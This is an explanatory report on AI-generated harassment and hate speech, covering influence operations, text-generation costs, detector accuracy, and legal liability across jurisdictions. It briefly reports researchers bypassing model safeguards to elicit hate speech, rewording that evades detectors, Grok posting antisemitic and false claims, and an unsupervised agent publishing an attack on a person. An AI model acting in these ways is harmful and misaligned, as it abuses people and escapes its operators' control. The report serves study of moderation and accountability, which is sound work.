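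OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The comparison between the accounts supports this because all the tweets came from the same model and the same request, although their wording differed and the accounts had different kinds of followers. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views, so audience size doesn't explain the whole difference in views. The operation's output mostly praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West, so the tweets are better evidence about political posts in general than about personal abuse.

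#### Harassment of Chinese dissidents

The most serious harassment in the 2026 report came from what a ChatGPT user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints from people posing as foreign residents, and efforts to stir up anger over American tariffs.

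The operation seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report that closely followed the rejected plan. OpenAI found matching posts on several sites, but they did not appear to come from its models. The tweets typically had no likes or replies, the YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular of the operation's images on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

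The user also described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics for pressuring critics. Some of these tactics targeted dissidents' families and mental health. Operators claimed to have spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone. They also claimed to have posted abusive replies to another critic, Hui Bo, until he argued back, and then to have filed thousands of complaints about his answers. X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

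Likes and views are a poor measure of this kind of harm. A threatening message can be effective even if only one person reads it, whereas a divisive post needs an audience. The campaign against Hui would have succeeded if it had driven away his audience, even if no reader sympathized with it. OpenAI's finding that posts had little engagement is therefore more reassuring about the operation against Takaichi than about the harassment of dissidents.

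It is also uncertain how much of the harassment was automated. The user mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own computers, but OpenAI could not see what those models had written. Many of the tactics do not require a language model. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States, breaking into their livestreams and publishing one dissident's personal information. OpenAI's summary of that case does not mention machine-written text.

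#### Help with delivery

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two further groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users wrote posts in the voices of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. These users also asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

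A language model can therefore reduce the work of posting abuse as well as writing it. Kilcher had to build his posting software himself in 2022, whereas these users could ask a chatbot to write much of theirs. But the code does not give a fake account any followers.

### What does the text cost?

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. The cost of a set of messages is:

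cost = messages × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Prices differ between models and change often. For illustration, suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 300 tokens of instructions and a reply of 60 tokens, or about 45 words, would cost:

300 × $0.000002 + 60 × $0.00001 = $0.0012

At that rate, 100,000 short posts would cost $120. Asking for seven posts at a time, as the Rybar user did, would reduce the total to about $69, because the instructions would be sent only once for every seven posts.

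An agent that researches its target costs much more, because it may reread its instructions and everything it has found at each step. If it takes 30 steps and reads an average of 30,000 tokens at each, it reads 900,000 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of output, the attack would cost $1.90. Carefully personalised abuse of one victim is therefore cheap, as is mass abuse without the research, but researching 100,000 people this way would cost $190,000.

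The Rybar user's plans give some idea of what the rest of a campaign costs. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The user proposed fake accounts, paid articles, local agents and public events, though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the work on the ground. The $120 for 100,000 short posts would be 0.02 percent of that budget, or 0.2 percent if the model cost ten times as much.

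At 20 posts a day, the rate in the Trolling Stone operation, 14 accounts would take about a year to publish 100,000 posts. At the original price, generating the text would cost 1 percent of the $600,000 budget only if the campaign published five million posts a year, which would take about 685 accounts posting 20 times a day.

Text is now a small part of the cost largely because models have replaced the people who used to write it. If a worker earning $9 an hour takes two minutes to write a post, each post costs 30 cents and 100,000 posts cost $30,000. If the worker instead spends 20 seconds checking a machine-written post, the checking costs 5 cents, about 40 times as much as generating the text.

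A language model can save money even if most of its output is unusable. Generating and checking one post costs about 5.1 cents in this example. If only one post in four is usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents, which is still less than writing it by hand. The model stops saving money only when fewer than about one in six posts are usable. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) used a more detailed model of propagandists' costs and also found that even a relatively unreliable language model would save money.

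The savings from automation may matter most to people who could never have afforded writers. A government that already employs hundreds of people can save some of their time, but a single harasser can now produce as much text as used to require a staff. The harasser may not need a large audience either, since they can message the target directly.

### How common is it?

None of these cases shows how common automated abuse is. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many abusive messages people receive and how many of those a model wrote. OpenAI's figure of "hundreds of actors" in 2022 covered every kind of misuse, and OpenAI didn't give a total number of users. Its later reports describe selected cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, covers ten, ranging from employment scams to comment spam apparently from the Philippines. A rise in the number of published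 cases could mean that misuse is growing or that OpenAI is getting better at finding it.

Developers also see only what happens on their own services. They cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, as the Chinese operation reportedly did. When an operator switches between companies, as Shambaugh's attacker did, each company sees only part of the activity. The most careful harassers are probably the least likely to appear in any developer's report.

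Public cases are also unusual in how they came to light. GPT-4chan is known because its creator made a video about it. Shambaugh had the technical knowledge to investigate his attacker and a blog where he could publish the results. In a comment on one of his posts, an anonymous reader claimed to have deleted a social media page after a stalker used 300 bots to send insults containing personal information. Nobody has verified the claim, and it may be false or mistaken about the technology. But a real case of this kind could easily go unreported except in a blog comment.

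Case reports are also poor evidence of how much abuse the models added. The Chinese operation used large numbers of human staff to harass dissidents, and 4chan was full of hate speech before Kilcher's bots arrived. Some of the machine-written messages presumably replaced ones that people would have written anyway, while others would not have existed without a model. Counting them all as additional abuse would exaggerate the technology's effect. But some campaigns that could have happened without a model became larger or more persistent because of one, and a count limited to campaigns that needed a model would miss them.

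Court records could provide better evidence about private harassment, since investigators can sometimes obtain both the messages and the harasser's conversations with a chatbot, but they would cover only the cases that victims reported and prosecutors pursued. To estimate how common automated harassment is, a platform could take a random sample of the harassment its users report and work out which messages came from a model. The platform would see the accounts and their posting patterns, but without the harasser's chatbot records, it would have to judge partly from the text itself.

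## Can machine-written abuse be detected?

Software can detect most of the explicit hate speech that language models write, but it also flags a lot of harmless text and misses much of the hostility expressed without insults. Detecting whether a text is hateful is a separate task from detecting whether a machine wrote it. A platform that bans hate speech would remove a hateful post whether a person or a model wrote it, so content usually matters more than authorship for moderation. Nearly all tests of detectors concern hate speech, so they are weak evidence of how well detectors catch insults or threats aimed at one person.

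### Precision, recall and F1

A detector usually gives each text a score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold above which it flags the text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but usually also produces more false alarms, so recall rises and precision falls. The F1 score combines the two:

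F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If one text in ten is hateful and a detector flags every text, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. The plain average of the two would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Shen and colleagues ran eight detectors on the texts they had collected for HateBench. After they left out refusals, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts remained. They averaged each detector's F1 for finding hateful texts and its F1 for finding harmless ones. The table shows five of the eight detectors, with the scores from the 2026 replication, which also tested a newer OpenAI detector.

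| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, 2025 study | F1, 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.844 |
| OpenAI, older version | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.838 |
| OpenAI, newer version | – | – | – | 0.838 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.818 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.811 |

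The precision and recall figures are from the 2025 study. TweetHate, a free detector trained on tweets, had the best F1 score. OpenAI's detector caught more of the hate speech but also raised more false alarms.

All eight detectors did better on the machine-written texts than on people's comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Perspective scored 0.679 on the human comments. Shen and colleagues found that the human comments were more varied, probably because the machine-written texts all came from a handful of short requests. Machine wording alone does not seem to hide hate speech from a detector.

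### Why did scores fall on GPT-4's text?

Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and the score of OpenAI's detector fell from 0.905 to 0.658. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4's wider vocabulary and more unusual wording, and to its more frequent profanity, even in harmless texts. Profanity appeared in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. Perspective classified 82 percent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46 percent of GPT-4's.

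Perspective's score fell because it flagged harmless swearing, while it missed almost none of GPT-4's hate speech. GPT-4 wrote 726 harmless texts and 321 hateful ones. If Perspective wrongly flagged 54 percent of the harmless texts, it raised about 390 false alarms. With that many, its F1 score could reach 0.621 only if it caught about 98 percent of the hateful texts.

The test itself probably caused much of that swearing. Becker and colleagues noticed that models with bypassed safeguards swore even in texts that were not hateful, and two-thirds of the requests in both studies used a bypass. Ordinary use of GPT-4 would have produced far less swearing. The finding suggests that detectors overreact to profanity, but it is weak evidence that hate speech gets harder to detect as models improve. Becker and colleagues report that detectors also do worse on GPT-5, but the GPT-5 model they tested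 wrote no hate speech, so the detectors' errors could only have been false alarms.

### What did the replication change?

The replication largely confirmed the ranking. On the original texts, TweetHate again came first, and Perspective again did much worse on GPT-4's text (0.613) than on GPT-3.5's (0.933). TweetHate's score had barely dropped on GPT-4's text in the first study, but in the second it fell from 0.909 to 0.746.

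For each detector, Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on the same texts used to test it. This overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because a platform has to set its threshold before it knows the correct labels. The choice of threshold made a large difference for Perspective and OpenAI's newer detector, and a much smaller one for TweetHate.

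The new thresholds may also have caused a cluster of false alarms. In one comparison, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, such as a remark by someone who was glad to be gay. Shen and colleagues had found that group names were among the words that most influenced a detector's classifications. A detector that reacts to group names can silence the people it is supposed to protect, as the word filter on Microsoft's chatbot Zo did.

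Deliberate rewording can get most hate speech past these detectors. Shen and colleagues somewhat overestimated how often it works, partly because they selected their test texts with one threshold for OpenAI's detector and judged the results with another. Six of the 120 texts already counted as undetected before they were reworded. On a fresh sample, the success rate was still high, but about six percentage points lower on average.

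OpenAI's newer detector was no better than the older one at recognising ordinary machine-written hate speech, but it was about five percentage points harder to evade. It also came first on the texts that Becker and colleagues generated themselves. That result deserves less weight because GPT-5-mini had labelled those texts, so the detector was scored on how well it agreed with another OpenAI model.

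Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to rerun the many studies that used Perspective's scores.

### Hostile arguments without slurs

The HateBench texts are mostly blunt. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested 12 detectors and language models on "soft" hate speech, which looks like reasonable argument. Such speech typically combines a value most people share with a claim about a group, and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. For example, "A village depends on people who turn up and help. I have yet to see a Ruritanian at a litter pick" suggests that Ruritanians don't belong in the village, without demanding anything.

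The researchers used a language model to turn each of 4,745 recognisably hateful posts from existing collections into an argument for the same conclusion. They then made two vaguer versions, one that referred to the group indirectly and one that also disguised the hostility. The table shows the percentage of texts that the systems flagged as hateful.

| | Original posts | Argument | Group named indirectly | Hostility disguised |
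|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Confirmed as hostile by human raters | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

Raters found no hostile conclusion in more than a third of the most disguised texts they checked (last row), so a detector that ignored those texts was arguably right. But this explains only part of the fall in detection. Even if raters would have found a hostile conclusion in every text the systems flagged, the systems would have caught only about a third of the texts with such a conclusion (21.2 / 64.0).

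The test also didn't measure false alarms. A detector that flags everything would score 100 percent in every column, so Gemma's scores may be high partly because it flags almost any text about a sensitive subject.

To find out why the models failed, Su and colleagues gave three of them the unstated step in each argument, such as the claim that the group harms the community. Qwen3 4B, a small model, caught 92 percent of the most disguised texts with this step, up from 23 percent without it. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but don't reconstruct the missing reasoning. They may be right, but the added step often states openly what the original text only implied, so the models were also judging an easier text.

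Detection was weakest for hostility based on politics or social class, which is often phrased as a policy proposal. I doubt better software could solve this completely, because a sincere complaint about public spending and a veiled attack on newcomers may use the same words.

### Language models as moderators

A general-purpose language model can act as a detector if someone gives it a definition of hate speech and asks whether a text fits it. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels on 86 percent of the original HateBench texts. Its F1 score for finding hateful texts was 0.865, about the same as the best specialised detector's. Its F1 score was higher for texts about Christians (0.959) than for texts about Asian people (0.754) or Black people (0.761).

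Different models often classify the same text differently. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven moderation systems. They built 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call for exclusion or harm. Every group appeared with every phrase, so if a system classified sentences about two groups differently, the rest of the sentence could not be the cause.

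The seven systems were Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more measured. The systems agreed more on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education, class or personal interests.

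Some of that disagreement is probably about what counts as hateful rather than how to detect it. The United Nations definition does not list education or hobbies, so a system could reasonably treat contempt for golfers as rude but not hateful. The systems also disagreed widely over Christians, which is harder to excuse because practically every definition includes religion.

Fasching and Lelkes also included some positive sentences that used a slur as the name of a group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems tended to go by the overall sentiment. Flagging every slur penalises people who use one affectionately about themselves, while going by sentiment lets through sarcastic praise. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are better evidence that moderation systems differ than of how any current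 system behaves.

The instructions a model receives can also change its verdicts. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four models with 16 assigned personality types and found that both the model and the personality affected how often the verdicts disagreed with human labels. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites several studies with similar disagreements between models, and concludes that such systems have no single, stable notion of hate speech. Whether a platform removes a post may therefore depend on which supplier's model it uses.

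Language models also rely too heavily on swear words to identify hate, as older detectors do. Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, sorted test sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. Perspective and four open-weight models did worst on hateful sentences without swearing and harmless sentences with it. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences reduced accuracy sharply, and more for larger models.

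Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was much better at ignoring irrelevant swear words. But its smallest version caught fewer than 1 percent of the most disguised texts in SoftHateBench, apparently because it couldn't follow their arguments.

### Why most flagged posts may be harmless

A detector's false alarms matter far more on a real platform, where hardly any posts are hateful, than in HateBench, where nearly half the texts were. If 1 percent of posts are hateful, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, then in 10,000 posts it will flag 90 of the 100 hateful posts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged posts will be hateful.

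In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same recall of 90 percent and the same false alarm rate of 5 percent, precision depends entirely on how common hate speech is:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Share of flagged posts that are hateful |
|---|---|
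| 46 percent (HateBench) | 94 percent |
| 1 percent | 15 percent |
| 0.29 percent (Twitter, 2022) | 5 percent |

The Twitter figure is an average across eight languages. It comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), in which native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. The example also assumes better detector performance than HateBench measured. On HateBench, TweetHate caught 81 percent of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1 percent of posts were hateful, only about 9 percent of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

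In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), detectors performed much worse on real posts than on short sentences written to test them. Their average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2 percent on the test sentences, 40 percent on the collections that researchers normally use, and 9.4 percent on a random sample of tweets from a single day in 2022.

The 2026 audit found no threshold that gave any detector both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech, but only by flagging a much larger number of harmless tweets. Many of the false alarms were insults or swearing that did not target a protected group.

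People presumably wrote most of those tweets, since the sample predates ChatGPT. A large increase in machine-written hate speech would make detectors more precise. If the hateful share of posts rose tenfold, from 0.29 to 2.9 percent, the precision of the detector in the example would rise from 5 to 35 percent. Moderators would also have ten times as many hateful posts to handle.

#### Ranking posts for human review

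A detector that is too unreliable to delete posts can still help people decide which ones to read first. About half of the hateful tweets in the audit were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. Moderators who read only those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

Human review is still expensive. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that three moderators would check each tweet, each earning $20 an hour and checking 100 tweets an hour, which comes to 60 cents per tweet. With one hateful tweet in every 22 checked, finding each one would cost about $13, whereas a language model can write a short post for a fraction of a cent.

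Moderators don't need to find every hateful post, however, because most reach few people. The researchers simulated a system that ranked tweets by both hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares). For English tweets, it could prevent 80 percent of engagement with hateful content at a cost of about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. This is encouraging for public hate speech but much less so for harassment, because a threat that only its target reads gets no likes and would rank near the bottom.

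Language models could take over some of the reading from human moderators. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) argue that checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive. They describe systems in which faster software handles the easy cases and a language model examines the doubtful ones or summarises the evidence for a moderator.

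The cost may not rule out wider use, though false alarms would be a bigger obstacle. At an illustrative price of $0.0007 per post, checking all 375 million tweets and retweets from the day in the audit would have cost about $260,000. Over a year, that would come to about $96 million, or roughly 2 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

### Judging accounts instead of wording

Platforms can also look at how an account behaves. Twitter seems to have dealt with scams largely in this way. Of 147 scam tweets in the audit, 78 disappeared because Twitter suspended the account and only 5 because someone deleted the tweet. Of 231 hateful tweets, 18 disappeared because Twitter suspended the account and 27 because someone deleted the tweet, though users may have deleted some of these themselves.

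The audit also looked at accounts whose sampled tweet was harmless, and found signs of a problem in the records of those that Twitter suspended. The suspended accounts were typically 112 days old, had 21 followers and had posted 116 other tweets that day. The accounts that Twitter left alone were typically 1,035 days old, had 401 followers and had posted 15 other tweets. On average, 23 percent of the suspended accounts' other tweets looked like scams, compared with 0.2 percent for the rest.

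Combining an account's posts also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose that 1 percent of accounts are abusive, each account posts 20 times, half of an abusive account's posts are hateful, and ordinary accounts post nothing hateful. With the same error rates as before, the detector would on average wrongly flag one post from an ordinary account (20 × 0.05) and flag 9.5 posts from an abusive account (10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.05).

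If the platform investigates only accounts with at least five flags, it will pick out about 99 percent of the abusive accounts and 0.26 percent of the ordinary ones. About 80 percent of the accounts it investigates will be abusive, even though only a small minority of individual flagged posts are hateful.

The real improvement would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that false alarms are random. They fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who swear a lot or often write about their own religion or sexuality. A platform that automatically suspended accounts after five flags would drive out some of these users, so a person should still read the posts.

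Comparing accounts with one another could expose a campaign even if each message looks innocent. If forty new accounts all reply to the same woman within an hour, paraphrasing the messages doesn't hide that pattern. This approach should also work on polite arguments and in languages that detectors handle badly. But real football supporters can all reply to one person just as suddenly, and many automated accounts are harmless, including those that post weather warnings. Behaviour can show that accounts are automated or working together, but a moderator still has to read the messages to decide whether they are abusive.

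The evidence for this approach is also indirect. Tonneau and colleagues studied which accounts Twitter suspended. They did not test for coordination or examine whether behaviour could identify accounts that spread machine-written hate speech. On 4chan, behaviour exposed one of the GPT-4chan bots but apparently not the other nine.

Account behaviour is least useful for detecting a harasser who sends only a few messages. If someone uses a model to write one frightening message and sends it from an ordinary account, the platform has no pattern to detect. Its moderators will probably learn of the message only if the recipient reports it.

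## Who is answerable for machine-written abuse?

The person who asks a language model for abuse and sends it to someone is the easiest to hold responsible, because laws on threats and harassment apply to what people send, whoever wrote it. The law is much less settled for the company that made the model, a platform whose own chatbot posts the abuse, and someone who leaves an agent running without checking what it writes. It also varies between countries, especially on hate speech, which can be a crime in Europe but is mostly protected in the United States.

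### The user who asks

Suppose a member of a football club asks a chatbot for a frightening message and sends it to Maria, the club's treasurer. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry it out, or is reckless about causing that fear. If the message is vicious but not threatening, the Communications Act 2003 may still apply, because it covers "grossly offensive" messages on public networks. Repeated messages may break the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which, for a single victim, requires at least two incidents and a sender who knows, or ought to know, that they amount to harassment.

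None of these offences depends on who chose the words. The Communications Act also covers anyone who causes a grossly offensive message to be sent, which might include a user who gets Grok to post abuse from its own account.

Inflammatory text is harder to prosecute. Under the Public Order Act 1986, threatening, abusive or insulting words that stir up racial hatred can be an offence, but for religious hatred the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up that hatred. The polite post about the Ruritanians' floodlights would probably not meet either test.

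In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most offensive speech, and the Supreme Court has recognised no exception for hate speech. The Amendment does not protect true threats, but under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would see the words as threatening violence. Federal stalking law also covers repeated online conduct intended to harass or intimidate, if it causes substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of death or serious injury.

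Publishing ten thousand machine-written posts demeaning Ruritanians would therefore probably not be a crime in the United States, but a single credible threat to Maria could be. The posts might well be criminal in the European Union, where a 2008 law requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race, religion and ethnic origin. In all these places, the law is of little use if nobody can identify the sender.

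### The company that makes the model

The UK regulates some chatbots as online services. The Online Safety Act applies to services on which users share content with one another (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026) and to search services. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) confirms that this leaves a gap. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its replies, but not one that only generates its own text for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over Grok's sexualised images, but not the standalone Grok service in the same way.

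The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gave ministers the power to close the gap, but they have not yet used it. A consultation on how to do so opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Ofcom can fine companies that break the Act up to £18 million or 10 percent of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with qualifying revenue of £5 billion could therefore be fined up to £500 million.

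The planned change concerns illegal content, so it might not stop a chatbot from writing lawful insults. Grok's posts about football disasters were cruel, but it is unclear whether they were illegal.

In the United States, the main uncertainty is whether Section 230 protects the developers of language models. This 1996 law prevents online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and anyone who helped create or develop the information counts as a provider. Microsoft could have argued that users provided the words Tay repeated on command, but a developer has a much weaker argument when its model turns a one-line request into a detailed insult. Addicting Info's *Section 230 explained* warns that the law may not cover AI-generated content.

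Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it does protect. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible. A company that would eventually win may now have to spend more on its defence.

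Even without Section 230, developers would not be liable for every insult. Maria would need grounds for a claim, and calling her a clown is an opinion. She would have a better case if the model had falsely accused her of theft, because a false statement of fact can be defamatory. Developers might also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death.

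A German court has gone further on false statements. Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich treated Google's AI-written search summaries as the company's own content and issued a temporary injunction against it, after the summaries wrongly connected two Munich publishers with scams. The same reasoning could apply to Grok's false claim that a stranger owned an offensive account. But the ruling was preliminary, came from a regional court, and concerned a summary shown to people who had only typed in a search. A company could argue that a user who deliberately requests a lie bears more of the blame.

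### What the companies' own rules prohibit

AI companies also set rules for their customers. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok. SpaceXSI is the name xAI now uses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Bans threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation | Bans humiliating, bullying or harassing individuals, and coordinating harassment | Bans "abusive" activity, stalking, defamation and doxing (publishing private information), but does not name harassment |
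| Hateful content | Bans hate-based violence, but has no general rule on hate speech | Bans promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination | Does not name it, but bans content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction |
| Satire | Not mentioned | Exempts clearly disclosed parody and satire from its ban on impersonation | Not mentioned |

xAI's rule on illegal content has an odd consequence. A request for Holocaust denial would break it in Germany, where denial is a crime, but not necessarily in the United States. The rule against "abusive" activity might still apply, but the policy does not define the word.

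Anthropic's exemption for satire allows a user to write a disclosed parody in a minister's voice, but its separate ban on humiliating individuals has no such exemption. Read literally, that ban would cover a good deal of political comedy.

OpenAI's Model Spec covers how its models should behave, so it can fill some gaps in the policy for users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule in the 2025 version against hateful content directed at protected groups. The policy has no general rule against hate speech by users, but that does not mean ChatGPT is supposed to write it.

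Companies enforce these policies mainly by closing accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), but that figure covers every kind of violation, so we can't tell from it how many users were harassing people.

In July 2026, xAI sued a user who had allegedly made illegal images with Grok. According to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), this appears to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. A separate case against xAI in London, also over images, will test whether the developer is responsible for what users make.

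A policy is a contract between the company and the user, so the target of the abuse normally can't sue under it. Even the company may have trouble enforcing it. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not display its terms conspicuously enough. The ruling concerned a clause about where users may sue, but a user accused of breaking the abuse rules could make a similar argument.

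### The platform that carries the text

If a user copies an insult from a chatbot and posts it on a social network, Section 230 generally protects the network in the United States because the user provided the text, even though a model wrote it. It is harder to say whether the network is protected when its own chatbot posts the insult, as Grok does on X.

X's own rules prohibit attacking people for their race, gender or religion. The Daily Beast's *X suspends its own chatbot after Grok spews hate speech again* reports that X suspended Grok's account for about 20 minutes. Suspension is a sensible penalty for a person, who might behave better afterwards, but it doesn't change a model.

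In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to have systems that protect all users from illegal content and children from some legal but harmful content. Abuse of adults that breaks no law therefore falls largely outside these duties.

The EU's Digital Services Act places broader duties on the largest platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks that its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and serious harm to people's well-being (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

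The European Commission contacted X within days of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (2025). It sent X formal questions about the posts that September, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of Grok, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and whether it submitted a special risk report before adding Grok to the platform. The announcement's main example is sexualised images, but the duties it cites could also cover illegal hate speech.

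PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the Commission is examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The switch could affect how many users see abusive posts, including those written by people.

The investigation was still undecided in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If a platform can leave out its own chatbot, the duty to assess risks does little to prevent abuse by that chatbot. Vergnolle also doubts that regulators can enforce the law on more disputed material if they fail in a case about images of child abuse.

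The EU has already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but for other breaches, including its misleading blue checkmarks. That decision took two years. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging it in court with the support of the US government.

### The operator of an agent

An agent may publish abuse that no person requested. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who is responsible for an agent's actions in a dispute over an AI agent from Perplexity that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking a federal hacking law. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges limited the ruling to that law and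 left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including civil claims for harm.

By the same reasoning, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could not be responsible for its post, and the next question would be whether its operator was. But the comparison is imperfect, because Perplexity's users had told their agent to shop, while the operator in Shambaugh's case denied ordering the attack.

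Laws that require intent do not fit such a case well. Techdirt describes the same problem with two AI companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Prosecution under the hacking law seemed unlikely, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. US stalking law also requires intent, and Shambaugh's attacker may have been careless without intending to harass anyone.

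In the United States, a private person can generally win a defamation claim by showing that the defendant was negligent about whether a damaging statement was true. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Negligence is the more natural test for an unsupervised agent, because a court can ask what precautions a sensible operator would have taken. An operator who learns of a false post and leaves it online is in a worse legal position than one who never saw it.

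In the UK, a single post may not amount to harassment, which requires repeated conduct. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform deciding whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. This helps the platform decide what to remove, but it doesn't prove in court what that person intended.

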